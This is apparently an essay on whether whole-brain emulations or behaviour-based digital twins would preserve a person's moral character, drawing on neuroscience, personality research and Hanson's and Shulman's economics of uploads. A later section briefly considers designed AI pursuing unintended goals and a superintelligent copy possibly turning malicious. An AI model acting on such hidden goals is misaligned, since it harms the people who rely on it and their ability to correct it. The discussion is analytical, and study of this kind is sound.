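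The evidence gives much more reason to worry about shared errors as large as a drug's effects than about independent errors of 10% at individual synapses, provided that those at synapses really are independent. A shared error comparable to a dose of citalopram could modestly change how much the copy minds hurting people. One comparable to a dopamine agonist could give an impulse-control disorder to perhaps one copy in ten that would not otherwise have had one.

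No one in these studies became a psychopath. Psychopathy is a lasting combination of callousness, lack of remorse, manipulation and antisocial behaviour that usually begins early in life. The volunteers on levodopa still wanted about as much money to hurt a stranger as to hurt themselves, whereas a psychopath would presumably have accepted much less to hurt the stranger. Patients who gamble because of dopamine agonists can be ashamed of it, and most stop gambling when they stop taking the drug. The patients in this report who came closest to psychopathy had lost brain tissue.

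But drug studies only cover chemical changes that doctors consider safe and a living brain can survive. A programming mistake in an emulation could remove serotonin from one region and triple it in another, which no drug does, and that might destroy the person's character.

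## Does a copy need a body to react as the original did?

Even if an emulation of the woman with the wallet got her brain chemistry right, it would have no stomach to tighten at the thought of keeping the money unless its builders simulated one. Whether that would change its emotions depends on how much emotions rely on bodily reactions, which psychologists have debated since the 1880s.

In 1884, William James proposed that an emotion is the perception of changes in one's own body. On his view, fear consists of feeling one's heart race and hands tremble, and does not cause those changes. The physiologist Walter Cannon disagreed, pointing out that cats still behaved emotionally after losing the entire sympathetic nervous system, the nerves that prepare the body for fight or flight. He also objected that fear and rage change the internal organs in much the same way, so these changes couldn't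 determine which emotion a person feels.

Antonio Damasio defends a modern version of James's view. In *The nature of feelings*, Damasio and Carvalho (2013) define feelings as mental experiences of body states, including compassion and gratitude as well as hunger and pain. But Damasio also thinks the brain can take a shortcut, which he calls the "as-if body loop". The brain activates its own map of the body as though the stomach had tightened, when it hasn't. If the shortcut works well, a copy might need only the map, and not a body, to react as the original did.

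### What happens when the body changes first

Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, sped up a mouse's heart without acting directly on its brain. They used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into the heart muscle, then fitted the mouse with a vest whose lamp shone through the skin of its chest. The lamp drove the heart at 900 beats per minute for half a second out of every two seconds.

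The mice did not seem to mind the racing heart in itself. They spent as much time in the half of a box where the lamp came on as in the other half. But on a raised maze, they spent less time than control mice on the arms without walls. Pacing the heart at 660 beats per minute, which is within the normal range, had no such effect. In another test, thirsty mice pressed a lever for water. Pacing made no difference until the researchers replaced the water with a mild shock on 10% of presses. The paced mice then pressed more slowly, and three of the eight never finished. Control mice slowed down only when the risk of a shock reached 30%.

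Pacing also activated the posterior insula, an area of cortex that receives signals from the internal organs. When Hsueh and colleagues silenced it, all six paced mice finished the lever task, compared with one of six paced mice whose insula was working normally. Silencing it in mice with an ordinary heartbeat did not make them bolder. The insula therefore seems to relay the heart's effect on caution rather than produce caution in general.

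This is strong evidence that a change in the body can cause an emotional reaction, at least when there is already something to fear. But it doesn't show that a mouse with no heartbeat to sense would be fearless.

Carbon dioxide has a stronger effect in people. Patients who have lost the amygdala on both sides of the brain often show little fear of outside threats. In 2013, Justin Feinstein and colleagues had three of them take a deep breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013), the patients gasped and tried to rip off their masks. They called the feeling panic and said they had never felt it before.

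Carbon dioxide acts on the brainstem as well as the body, so the panic might have started in the brain. To avoid this problem, Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues retested two of the patients, identical twins, with isoproterenol, a drug that resembles adrenaline and acts mainly outside the brain (*Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions*, 2016). Both twins became anxious and one had a panic attack, as did 4 of 15 healthy women. The twin who panicked felt extremely short of breath, while her sister felt no breathlessness. This is consistent with panic depending on sensing the body, but two people are too few to show that it does.

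There is less evidence about ordinary moods. Poerio and colleagues messaged people ten times a day for five or seven days and asked about 21 bodily sensations (*Interoceptive attention and mood in daily life*). People who were paying more attention to their bodies also felt worse and more tired, according to the overview *Sensing and feeling*. But this may be because feeling bad makes people notice their bodies.

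The propranolol experiment in the previous section is a problem for the simplest bodily account of moral choice. Propranolol slows the heart. If a pounding heart stops people from approving of pushing a man off a footbridge, those who took the drug should have approved more often, but they approved less often. Propranolol also enters the brain, though, so the experiment can't isolate the heart's contribution.

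### Emotion after the signals are cut

A spinal cord injury interrupts many of the signals between brain and body, and higher injuries interrupt more of them. For *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, Hohmann (1966) interviewed 25 injured men about their emotions before and after the injury. Most reported less fear, anger and sexual excitement, and the decreases tended to be larger after higher injuries. One man with a neck injury had been alone in bed when he dropped a cigarette out of reach. He knew he could have burned to death and was surprised that he didn't feel afraid. Another said he was afraid of hard exams but no longer felt shaky or hollow in the stomach.

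But 23 of the 25 men said they had become more sentimental, describing weeping or a lump in the throat at goodbyes and touching films. The nerves for tears and throat sensation connect directly to the brain, bypassing the spinal cord. So the emotions that faded were mostly ones felt below the injury, as James would have predicted, although his theory doesn't explain why sentimentality increased.

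Hohmann was himself paraplegic, which helped the men speak openly with him. Some of them had told an earlier interviewer that their emotions had changed little, and they explained to Hohmann that they hadn't wanted to seem odd. But Hohmann already expected to find weaker emotions, and he was asking the men to remember how they had felt up to 17 years before.

Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues (1991), in *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings*, tried to correct these weaknesses. They trained interviewers to treat both theories as equally plausible and used questionnaires that separated bodily sensations, such as shaky hands, from thoughts and urges. Of 37 patients, 23 could recall comparable frights from before and after the injury. Their average score for the mental side of fear rose from 10.8 to 13.1, while the bodily score stayed at 7.6. Anger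 did not change reliably. When all the patients rated how their emotions had changed, 18 of the 20 average ratings indicated stronger emotion, and the results for patients with neck injuries were similar.

Surprisingly, people who had lost much of the feeling in their bodies reported as many bodily sensations as before. They may have been describing sensations in their heads and necks, or remembering recent frights more vividly than old ones. Paralysis may also give people more to be afraid of, which could hide a real loss of feeling.

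Some later findings are closer to Hohmann's. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) discusses an experiment by Pistoia and colleagues in which people with complete spinal injuries recognised emotions in faces normally but had difficulty judging their own reactions to frightening or angering scenes. The review *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution* cites research in which people with such injuries reported less anxiety and less intense emotions than healthy people. On the evidence as a whole, a high spinal injury probably dulls some emotions in some people but abolishes none.

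Pure autonomic failure is a more direct test of whether choices depend on a racing heart or sweating palms. In this disease, which begins in middle age, the nerves that produce such responses degenerate. Heims and colleagues, in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback of autonomic responses* (2004), gave patients the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from several decks and must learn that the decks with the biggest wins lose money overall. People with ventromedial damage like EVR's tend to do badly at it, and Damasio's group attributed this to missing bodily warnings. But the patients with autonomic failure did as well as healthy people at the task, at recognising facial expressions and in tests of understanding other people. They did worse only in a test of attributing emotions, a result that Heims and colleagues thought needed confirming.

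One suggestion is that the patients were protected because they fell ill late in life, after their brains had learned to do without the body's real response. If so, an emulation of an adult could benefit in the same way, but one that had to grow up without a body could not. However, *Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states* (2001) found that activity in the brainstem and cingulate cortex differed between patients with autonomic failure and healthy people. A copy without a body might therefore make the same choices as the original and still fail a comparison of brain activity.

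### Losing the insula, or nearly all movement

Some neuroscientists have argued that all human feelings arise in the insula. Damasio and colleagues tested this in *Persistence of Feelings and Sentience after Bilateral Damage of the Insula* (2013) by studying a man who had lost the insula on both sides to encephalitis at 48. He still had both emotional and bodily feelings. *The "Id" Knows More than the "Ego" Admits* reprints part of an interview with a patient who had the same damage. When the interviewer asked what he would say if his mind were really someone else's, he asked when the brain transplant had taken place.

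Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, describe a patient who still found pain distressing after losing the insula, the amygdala and the anterior cingulate cortex. This case refutes the claim that feelings need the insula, but not James's and Damasio's view that feelings depend on signals from the body. Damasio and Carvalho place the basis of feelings at every level of the nervous system, including regions well below the cortex, which also receive those signals.

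The cases also don't contradict the heart-pacing experiment. A brain can reorganise over years, but Hsueh and colleagues silenced the insula for only minutes. They also measured only one effect of one bodily signal. A partial loss can matter even if it doesn't abolish feeling. In *Attenuated sensitivity to the emotions of others by insular lesion*, Terasawa, Kurosaki and colleagues (2015) found that people with insula damage were less sensitive to other people's emotions. A copy with the same fault might not notice how upset the old man was.

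People with locked-in syndrome show that a person can keep a rich emotional life without being able to smile, shout or run away. They are awake and can think clearly but can move little except their eyes, usually after a stroke in the brainstem. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) notes that their quality of life is better than carers and relatives tend to assume. In one survey cited in *Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury*, most said they were happy. People who answer such surveys may be doing better than those who don't, and happiness is a poor guide to whether someone's moral dispositions have changed.

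### None of these people is without a body

The patients lost very different things, and each of them kept a good deal.

| Condition | What is lost | What still informs the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Complete spinal injury in the neck | Most sensation from the trunk and limbs; much of the brain's control over the sympathetic nerves | The vagus nerve; sensation from the face and throat; hormones and blood chemistry |
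| Pure autonomic failure | Most automatic changes in heart rate, blood vessels and sweating | Sensation from skin, muscles and breathing; hormones and blood chemistry |
| Destruction of both insulae | The main cortical area for signals from the organs | The same signals, arriving in the brainstem, hypothalamus and other parts of the cortex |
| Locked-in syndrome | Nearly all voluntary movement and speech | Often much of the body's sensation; heartbeat, breathing, hormones and blood chemistry |

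The vagus, a cranial nerve, carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut to the brain without passing through the spinal cord. Blood also brings the brain oxygen, sugar, carbon dioxide and hormones such as cortisol, even when nerves are damaged. An emulation with no body would lose all of this at once, which no patient could survive. The patients give good reason to think that a copy could do without some bodily signals, but their cases don't show whether it could do without all of them.

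### Three bodies for an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues say that an embodied emulation must receive hormones and other body-wide signalling molecules, among other inputs. They leave it to experiments to determine whether it needs the whole body. Builders could choose among three broad designs.

| Design | Signals from brain to body | Signals from body to brain | What might be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
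| No body | None; only words or other outputs to the outside world | Fixed resting values | Panic from lack of air; any emotion that builds up through the body; normal tiredness |
| Simple body | Commands to change heart rate, breathing and hormone release; when to sleep and wake | Heartbeat, blood pressure, stretch of the lungs, blood gases, hormone levels, effects of lost sleep | Feelings that depend on the gut, skin, face or muscles |
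| Detailed body | All of these, plus commands to muscles, gut, glands and blood vessels | All of these, plus touch, temperature, posture, digestion and signs of illness | Little in principle; in practice, whatever the builders model wrongly |

Even if a copy has no body, the program running it must choose values for the signals its brain would normally get from one. Neurons in the brainstem respond to carbon dioxide and to signals from the heart and lungs. If the program set all these inputs to zero, the copy's brain might react as though the heart had stopped. Holding them at normal resting values would be safer. The copy would then be somewhat like a patient with autonomic failure, whose heart hardly responds to fear, except that the copy's simulated hormone levels and breathing would never change either.

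A rough calculation suggests how much a simple body might add. Let s be how threatening a situation seems and b how aroused the body is, from 0 at rest to 1 at most. Suppose that

fear = s(1 + kb)

where k is the strength of the body's influence. This form fits the mice, because a racing heart has no effect when nothing seems threatening (s = 0). If k is 0.4, full arousal raises fear to 1.4s. A copy whose body never left its resting state would have a fear of s, about 29% too low. A simple body that produced only 90% of the right arousal would give 1.36s, which is about 3% too low.

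The value of k is invented, and nobody has measured it for any human emotion. The formula also fails for suffocation, where the change in the body is itself the threat. But unless k is very large, even a crude body would restore most of the emotional reaction that the copy would otherwise lose.

Suppose each copy has kept 50 of the old man's euros. The copy without a body remembers him and judges that it has done wrong. Its brain sends a command to a stomach that isn't there, and the return signal stays at its resting value. Damasio's as-if loop might compensate for the missing feedback, and evidence from the patients with autonomic failure suggests that the copy's decisions could still be sound. But the original woman slept badly for two nights, which gave her many hours to think about the man. The copy might decide to return the money and then stop thinking about it.

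When the copy with a simple body thinks of the man, its heart speeds up, its cortisol rises and it lies awake as she did. It is probably also more likely to post the envelope through his door. Its stomach still doesn't tighten, so if she relied on that sensation as a warning, the copy might be slower to notice that it was about to do something it would regret.

A detailed body would include the stomach too, but the builders could get many more parts wrong. An oversensitive gut could make the copy feel sick whenever it handled money, and the copy might mistake the nausea for guilt. The builders would have to measure how the woman's own organs reacted to stress, as well as how organs work in general.

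All three outcomes are conjecture, but they are a reason to start with a simple body. A model of the heart, breathing, hormones and sleep would take almost no computing power compared with a model of 86 billion neurons. It would also be easy to fit to one person, because a wearable sensor can record someone's heart rate and sleep for years, and blood or saliva tests can track some hormones.

### How to find out with an animal

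Researchers have established that a racing heart can make a mouse more cautious, and that people can choose well and feel emotion after losing much of the feedback from their bodies. To find out how much of a body an emulation needs, researchers would have to run the same emulated brain with different bodies, which nobody can yet do even for a mouse.

Once an emulated mouse exists, researchers could repeat the experiments of Hsueh and colleagues. Before scanning a mouse's brain, they would record its behaviour on the raised maze and in the lever task many times to measure how much it varied from day to day. They would then run the emulation through simulated versions of both tests with each of the three bodies. The simplest body that kept the emulation's behaviour within the living mouse's range would be enough, at least for reproducing caution.

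A fourth version should receive signals of the living mouse's heartbeat, breathing and hormone levels recorded on another day. These signals would be realistic but not respond to anything the emulation did. If this version behaved normally and the one with fixed values did not, the brain would need realistic signals from a body but not a body that responds to it. If only the versions with a responsive body behaved normally, the brain would need those responses too.

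The researchers should also drive the simulated heart at 900 beats per minute. The emulation ought to become more cautious on the open arms of the maze, show no dislike of the half of the box where its heart is paced, and lose the extra caution when they silence its posterior insula. An emulation that passed the ordinary tests but failed these would be cautious for different reasons than the living mouse.

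An emulated zebrafish larva will probably be available much sooner. The larva has a heart and stress hormones, and its transparent body lets light reach the heart without surgery. Researchers could use it to test whether fear needs a responsive body, but they would need a mammal, and eventually human volunteers, to learn anything about guilt.

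## Would a faithful copy keep its character once it was running?

Suppose the builders got the woman's wiring, chemistry and body right, and on its first day the copy reacted to everything as she would have. Its character might still differ from hers a few years later. Its synapses might change in the wrong way as it learned. Even if it learned exactly as she did, its life would be very unlike hers, and that might change its character. People who could copy and edit it might also make more of whichever versions suited them, until most of the running copies no longer resembled her.

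These causes need different remedies. Better neuroscience could correct faulty learning, but it wouldn't make the copy less lonely or stop an employer from preferring a less scrupulous version.

### How experience changes a brain

Update rules describe how experience changes neurons and synapses. These changes happen at very different speeds, and the slower ones generally involve more chemistry.

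| Timescale | What happens in the brain | What it does for the woman with the wallet | How well researchers can model it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | Neurons respond to their inputs and fire | She sees the wallet and feels tempted | Well, for single neurons |
| Tenths of a second to seconds | Recently used synapses briefly strengthen or weaken | May help her keep the old man in mind while she decides | Fairly well |
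| Minutes to hours | Synapses strengthen or weaken lastingly | She remembers that she kept 50 euros | Models match laboratory stimulation, but perhaps not everyday activity |
| Days to weeks | Neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones | The episode affects how she treats other people's property | Poorly |

Most large brain models include only the fastest processes. The synapses never change in CerebroSim, which Feng and colleagues ran on a Chinese supercomputer in 2026, or in Shiu's model of the fruit fly. A copy of a person built this way would be a frozen emulation, meaning that its synapses would never change either.

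A frozen copy of the woman could keep her first reactions, such as temptation at the wallet and pity for the old man, for as long as the computer ran. But it could lose her moral equilibrium within minutes. If it kept 50 euros, it would form no lasting memory of doing so, because that requires synapses to change. Once its attention moved elsewhere, nothing would bring the guilt back, and it would never push an envelope through his door. People with damage to the hippocampus also forget events, but they can still pick up new habits, which the copy could not.

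To avoid this, builders need to know how each type of neuron changes after a given pattern of activity, and how that change depends on the neuron's state at the time. This information is hard to collect because the methods that show a synapse in full detail work only on dead tissue, so they capture each synapse only once. Microscopes can follow some synapses near the surface of a living mouse's brain for weeks, but they reveal little about the molecules inside. Researchers can also grow neurons in a dish and examine them at different times, but these neurons lack a body, sleep and the experiences that lead to emotions such as guilt.

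### Rules that are slightly wrong

An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might resemble a person who has taken a drug for years. It would probably think and speak normally but learn different lessons from events than the original person would. The volunteers who learned less from punishment after three weeks on escitalopram are a small-scale example.

Inherited differences in brain chemistry also support this. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) discusses a common variant of the COMT gene that researchers have linked to better working memory. The gene makes a protein that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. Storing a memory also seems to depend on how well neurons make and replace proteins, a process that few brain models represent.

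The comparison with drugs is only a rough guide. A drug affects both what someone feels in the moment and what they learn, so drug studies can't show how much of a change in character comes from learning.

A simple model shows why an error in the rules could escape notice. Let g be how guilty the woman feels at the thought of keeping someone's money. Suppose that experience strengthens this reaction at a steady rate a, and that it fades in proportion to its strength:

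dg/dt = a − λg

If a person's guilt builds up at a constant rate a and fades at λ times its current level, it settles at a/λ. If a copy's a is 5% too low and its λ is 5% too high, its guilt will eventually settle at 0.95/1.05, or about 90%, of the original's. But the copy starts with the guilt it inherited and only gradually replaces it with its own. If the original's guilt has already settled and its λ is 1 per year, the copy's guilt will be only 0.03% too weak after a day, so a test on the first day would miss the error. The gap grows to 0.8% after a month, 6% after a year and 9.5% after five years.

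In this model the error levels off. If guilt instead weakened by 0.1% each day, the copy would lose about 31% of it in a year and 84% in five years. Both models are invented, and nobody knows whether guilt in a real brain behaves like either.

Long-term behaviour is the hardest thing to validate. Builders could run a copy for five years, but they couldn't compare it with how the original person would have changed, because scanning would have destroyed that person's brain. Running the copy faster would save time only if its surroundings, including the people in it, ran faster too. With mice, researchers could scan some members of an inbred strain and let others live, then check whether the emulations changed over months in the same way as the living animals. This could reveal a faulty rule for how the brain changes if it made every emulation less sociable, but might miss a rule that was wrong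 for one mouse in particular.

If people differ mainly in their wiring and much less in how their synapses learn, builders could use one set of learning rules for everyone, perhaps with adjustments for genes such as COMT. If the rules differ more than that, a copy built with the shared set would start out with the woman's character but then learn from its experiences as an average person would.

### Leaving the old life behind

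Linssen and Koene expect that even a successful upload could change in personality, needs, desires and goals because it no longer has a biological body. They suggest testing it immediately after the procedure, before its new life has changed it much. That timing makes sense for finding mistakes in the scan. But an early test cannot distinguish the effects of faulty update rules from those of new circumstances, because both take time to appear.

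Copying could help here. Holden Karnofsky, in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, points out that a digital person could try out a way of life by making a copy that lived it, which would allow much cleaner comparisons than social scientists can make today. Builders could start several copies from the same saved state, put half of them in a simulation of the woman's old home and job, and give the other half the life of an upload. If the copies at home changed in ways that living people rarely do, the likely cause would be their update rules. If only the copies living as uploads changed, the likely cause would be their circumstances. Each group would need several copies, because even copies with the same life would diverge as small differences grew. The copies would also need to consent, since they might be people.

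To judge the results, the builders would need to know how much living people change. Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) found that 887 Americans expected the Big Five to change less over a lifetime than nearly all of 20 other characteristics. But in surveys that followed 166,971 people in four countries, average levels of the Big Five changed about as much as income, health and life satisfaction did, and often more.

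Individuals also change relative to each other. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* followed students for six years. Their agreeableness rose by 0.72 of a standard deviation on average, and the correlation between their first and last scores was only 0.50. With that correlation, we would expect a student who began more agreeable than 84% of the class to finish more agreeable than about 69%, with more than a one in four chance of finishing below the class average.

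Some of that movement is probably error in the questionnaires. *When Friends' and Society's Expectations Collide* used a statistical model that allows for such error and found correlations of about 0.70 for agreeableness and conscientiousness over four years of college. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* found stabilities of 0.73 to 0.80 for four personality scales in adults.

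These studies measured broad traits, which don't fully determine what a person will do. An agreeable person may still keep a stranger's wallet. But the studies do make it unreasonable to demand that a copy stay exactly as it was on the day of the scan, because the original would have changed too. A fairer standard would be that the copy changes only in ways the original might have. This takes Sandberg and Bostrom's idea that a copy's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, and applies it over years instead of moments.

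### Isolation and power

Everyone in those surveys kept their body, and most presumably kept some friends, but an upload might lose both. In *If Uploads Come First*, an early essay on the economics of uploading, Robin Hanson (1994) thought that an upload with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide. He expected even crude eyes and fingers to make life bearable for some uploads, who could write novels or do mathematics.

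No experiment has put a human being in that position, but Mars-500 came a little closer than ordinary life does. Six men spent 520 days in a mock spacecraft in Moscow. Mathias Basner and colleagues reported in 2014 that one had symptoms of depression for most of that time and another developed lasting trouble sleeping, while two showed no signs of distress. We can't estimate the average effect of isolation from six carefully chosen volunteers, who also had each other's company and knew when they would get out. Still, the experiment suggests that the same confinement could leave one person's copy almost unchanged and badly affect another's.

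An upload could also gain far more power than the original ever had, for example by controlling many copies of itself or the virtual world that other uploads live in. Psychologists disagree about how power affects people. In 2012, Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported that people who felt more powerful behaved more selfishly if they did not see being moral as central to who they were, and less selfishly if they did. They studied the power people feel in ordinary jobs and laboratory tasks, which is tiny compared with control over someone's whole environment.

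If the finding applies to uploads, a faithful copy might behave worse than the original ever did. Perhaps the woman would also have cheated people on a large scale if she had been able to, and nobody knew because she never had the chance. The copy would then have the same disposition as she did, but in new circumstances.

### Living at another speed, or in many copies

Hanson imagines uploads whose brains run 260 times as fast as ours. If such a copy promised its husband on Monday that it would call him the following Monday, it would have to remember the promise for five years of its own life. If he paused for ten seconds during the call, it would wait 43 minutes for him to continue. Even if all its update rules were right, its affection for him might fade for the same reasons it fades between people who rarely meet.

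Early human emulations are more likely to be slow. At the speed of the Fudan simulation, 1/120 of real time, one day for the copy would take four months. After what felt like a week's work, it might find that its children were more than two years older.

Copying the upload would put other strains on its character. If the woman had promised to look after her mother, would all 50 copies owe her mother a visit? Hanson similarly asks which copies should receive Christmas cards from friends, and which should be punished when one of them commits a crime. A copy that expected to exist for only an afternoon would also have less to fear from being caught, so if the original returned wallets partly because she worried about her reputation, the copy might keep them. *Imagining yourself as a digital person* responds to the worry that life as a temporary copy would be a bad deal, and tries to convey what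 accepting it might be like.

Hanson thinks copies living among a million others would try hard to be different, including in their values. As support, he claims without citing evidence that identical twins who live together differ much more than twins reared apart. In 1990, Thomas Bouchard and colleagues found that identical twins reared apart were about as similar in personality as those reared together. Copies might well want to stand out from each other, but research on twins gives little reason to think this would change their values much.

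### Which versions would multiply?

The values of a whole population of copies can also change when some copies multiply faster than others, even if no individual copy's values change.

Hanson bases this argument on wages. An uploaded contract lawyer might agree to another copy of herself as long as it could earn enough to make its life worth living. Lenders would pay for the hardware, and the copy would repay them from its earnings. She could keep making copies until wages fell to her minimum. Lawyers who wanted more would lose their jobs, and copies of whoever would accept the least would soon make up a large share of all contract lawyers. Across the economy, the most common values would be those of the few uploads most willing to put up with hard or short lives. Investors would speed this up by looking for capable people with extreme and pliable values, since they would be the most likely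 to repay a loan.

Suppose one copy agrees to work without rest and 99 refuse. Each year, employers quadruple the number of copies that agree and double the number that refuse.

| Year | Copies that insist on rest | Copies that accept work without it | Share that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 792 | 64 | 7% |
| 5 | 3,168 | 1,024 | 24% |
| 7 | 12,672 | 16,384 | 56% |
| 10 | 101,376 | 1,048,576 | 91% |

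Each copy has kept its original attitude to rest. The first kind has grown a thousandfold but is now a small minority. This outcome depends heavily on the difference in growth rates. If the second kind multiplied by 2.1 a year instead of 4, it would take 94 years to become the majority. A law that limited everyone to the same number of copies would prevent the shift.

Selection could also favour honesty. Hanson suggests that lenders could refuse to deal with an upload if any copy from the same family had deliberately defaulted, which would give them a good reason to choose the woman who returns wallets. He also expects people who copy themselves recklessly to lose out eventually, because selection would favour the values that bring the best long-term return on investment. It might be less likely to favour pity for someone who could never give anything in return.

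Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. An employer could save a worker's state when she was most alert, start a copy from it for each short task, and delete the copy an hour later. A worker who saw each deletion as a death would resist, and so would be less productive than one who saw it as no worse than forgetting an evening. The employer could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best performer as the template for the next generation, and delete the others.

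In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that shared values have greater drawbacks than Shulman supposed. Copies that adapt to different jobs become different people, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. He adds that property rights and contracts already let people with different values work together, and that an upload could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy existed. He accepts that workers trained from the same template would share values, but sees no reason to expect a whole society to do so.

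Hanson's objection weakens the case for enormous clans of like-minded copies. It does much less to address the worry about one person's character, because even in his own version, selection favors people who peacefully accept a short life. Both writers assume that uploads would compete for work in a lightly regulated market. If purpose-built AI did the same work more cheaply, there would be little demand for copies of the woman, and this kind of selection would affect her less.

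### Editing and resetting

Selecting among existing people is slower than changing one of them directly. Hanson mentions crude methods, such as the equivalent of drugs or even torture, that someone could try repeatedly from the same starting point. He does not recommend them, and he thinks human values vary enough to make them unnecessary. Shulman expects most experimental edits to leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill, but an employer could delete the failures and keep the occasional success. Under intense competition, companies might adopt an edit that made workers more productive even if it risked insanity or a change in values.

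Shulman also describes keeping values fixed by replacing each copy after a short time with a fresh one from the same saved state. This would prevent drift from both faulty update rules and new experiences. But suppose the woman's copy keeps the 50 euros on Tuesday, and that night its operator resets it to Monday's saved state. The new copy feels no guilt and makes no amends, because as far as it knows, it has never found a wallet. Like a frozen emulation, it has her dispositions without the process that corrects her lapses.

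It also matters who controls the resets. Karnofsky warns that whoever controls a virtual community could reset it to an earlier state whenever its religion or rulers were about to change. The same method could permanently protect basic rights. In either case, the copies could not outgrow a moral belief the controller wanted them to keep.

### Is a copy trustworthy because it began as a human?

Some people hope that emulation could be a safer route to advanced AI than designing a mind from scratch. A designed system might pursue goals nobody intended, whereas a faithful copy of a kind person would start with that person's pity, guilt and sense of fairness, without anyone having to define them in code. Its builders could also choose someone others had known for decades. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon argued more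 cautiously that emulation may help people build safe AI but would not itself be a stable resting point.

Karnofsky's essay gives this hope limited support, because it mostly assumes that digital people would be just like us and asks what would happen if they were easy to copy, speed up and control. He thinks the result could be very good or very bad, and that the early years could determine which. The essay does not try to show that copies would be safe, and a builder would still have to establish that they would be just like us.

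The most obvious objection is that people differ, and a faithful copy of a swindler has human values too. In *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy therefore ask whom to upload first. They would like a volunteer who avoids conflict, forms close relationships, cares about the welfare of all people and has long been content with life. They also suggest a training period, partly to let the selectors get to know the candidates and partly to let the candidates change their minds.

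Careful selection would help, but some of these criteria are questionable. Someone who avoids conflict might be slow to refuse a bad order from the company that runs the computer. Candidates would also know what the selectors wanted, and nobody could watch them handle the kind of power they might have as uploads. Feygin and colleagues themselves think an immortal, superintelligent copy would probably turn malicious at some point, whoever the original was. They give little argument for this, but if they are right, choosing a kind volunteer could only delay the danger. Market competition could also undo the selectors' work by producing many copies of people they had not chosen.

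Early copies may also be faulty. Hanson expects emulations to be unstable if they get details wrong, such as how hormones control emotion. Linssen and Koene warn that cheap, low-fidelity emulations could be prone to mental disorders, including new ones that depend on the model's design. Making a copy much cleverer than any human would require far larger changes than an antidepressant makes, and nobody knows how those changes would affect its conscience.

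Other AI systems may be easier to inspect than an emulation. Their developers choose the architecture, keep records of the training and can retrain the system if they dislike the result. An emulation's builders could read the state of every simulated neuron, but nobody designed the system they would be inspecting, and Linssen and Koene note that researchers cannot yet generally work out what a pattern of spikes means. This advantage of other AI systems is limited, because their developers don't fully understand them either and might be unable to remove a bad goal even after finding it.

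A faithful copy's human origin is a good reason to expect it to have something like a conscience, but a weak reason to give it powers no human has ever had. A recent, well-tested copy living a fairly ordinary life deserves roughly the trust that people placed in the original. That trust should shrink as the copy lives longer at unusual speeds, gains power or is edited. Timing is also a problem, because emulation can be a safer route to advanced AI only if it arrives first, and the Allen Institute expects a human emulation to take a few decades.

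### When is a change moral growth?

Suppose that after three years the copy no longer returns wallets. It might have joined a community of uploads that share everything, and gradually come to think that need matters more than property. It still makes sure the old man can pay for his dinner, and when it lets somebody down, it feels bad and tries to put things right. Many of us would disagree with its new opinion, but a living woman could have changed in the same way, so this is ordinary moral development, whether or not it is an improvement.

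If the copy stopped returning wallets because a faulty rule had weakened its guilt, it would have lost the original's equilibrium. The loss could be very gradual, and the copy might sincerely explain it as greater maturity. A change in character should be judged by whether it came from experience and reflection, through processes that work as the original's did, and by whether the copy can still recognise and repair its lapses. The size of the change does not settle the matter, since medical students become much more agreeable over six years without anything going wrong in their brains.

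This test measures fidelity, not goodness. If a programming error made a swindler's copy honest, the people it would otherwise have cheated would be better off, but the emulation would have failed to preserve the swindler's moral equilibrium.

Edits are harder to classify. If the woman's guilt had become so severe that she could not leave the house, the copy might ask for a small reduction, as a patient might ask for medication. An edit that helped it act on its own concerns again would restore its equilibrium. If an employer removed its guilt to stop it losing sleep, the edit would destroy that equilibrium, even if the copy later said it was grateful. Its gratitude would be poor evidence, because the edit could have produced that too. The builders could get better evidence by waking a copy saved before the edit and asking it. But the saved copy's disapproval would not be decisive for changes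 that came from experience, since people often come to accept things their younger selves would have condemned.

Power and isolation produce the least clear cases. A copy that slowly grew callous while running a virtual city would have changed through experience, as some living rulers have. For a while it might still feel ashamed and make amends when a friend told it what it had become. Once it no longer cared what the friend thought and felt no shame on its own account, it would have lost the original's equilibrium, even if every synapse had changed exactly as the original's would have.

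## Can a person's moral dispositions be copied from behaviour alone?

Nobody can yet scan a human brain well enough to build the copies described so far, but researchers and companies already copy people much more cheaply by collecting a person's answers to many questions and having a language model predict how that person would answer new ones. Researchers usually call such a behaviour-based copy a digital twin. If it kept the person's moral dispositions, emulating the brain would be a needlessly expensive way to reproduce them.

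### Making a copy from an interview

A language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. To make it imitate someone, builders can put that person's answers into the prompt, the text the model reads before it responds. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) prints a typical prompt. It opens by describing the model as the digital twin of a specific human, with instructions to treat the person's answers as evidence of how they behave, not as a script to copy. The person's interview and survey answers come next, followed by the new questions. Builders can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on people's answers so that its internal settings change.

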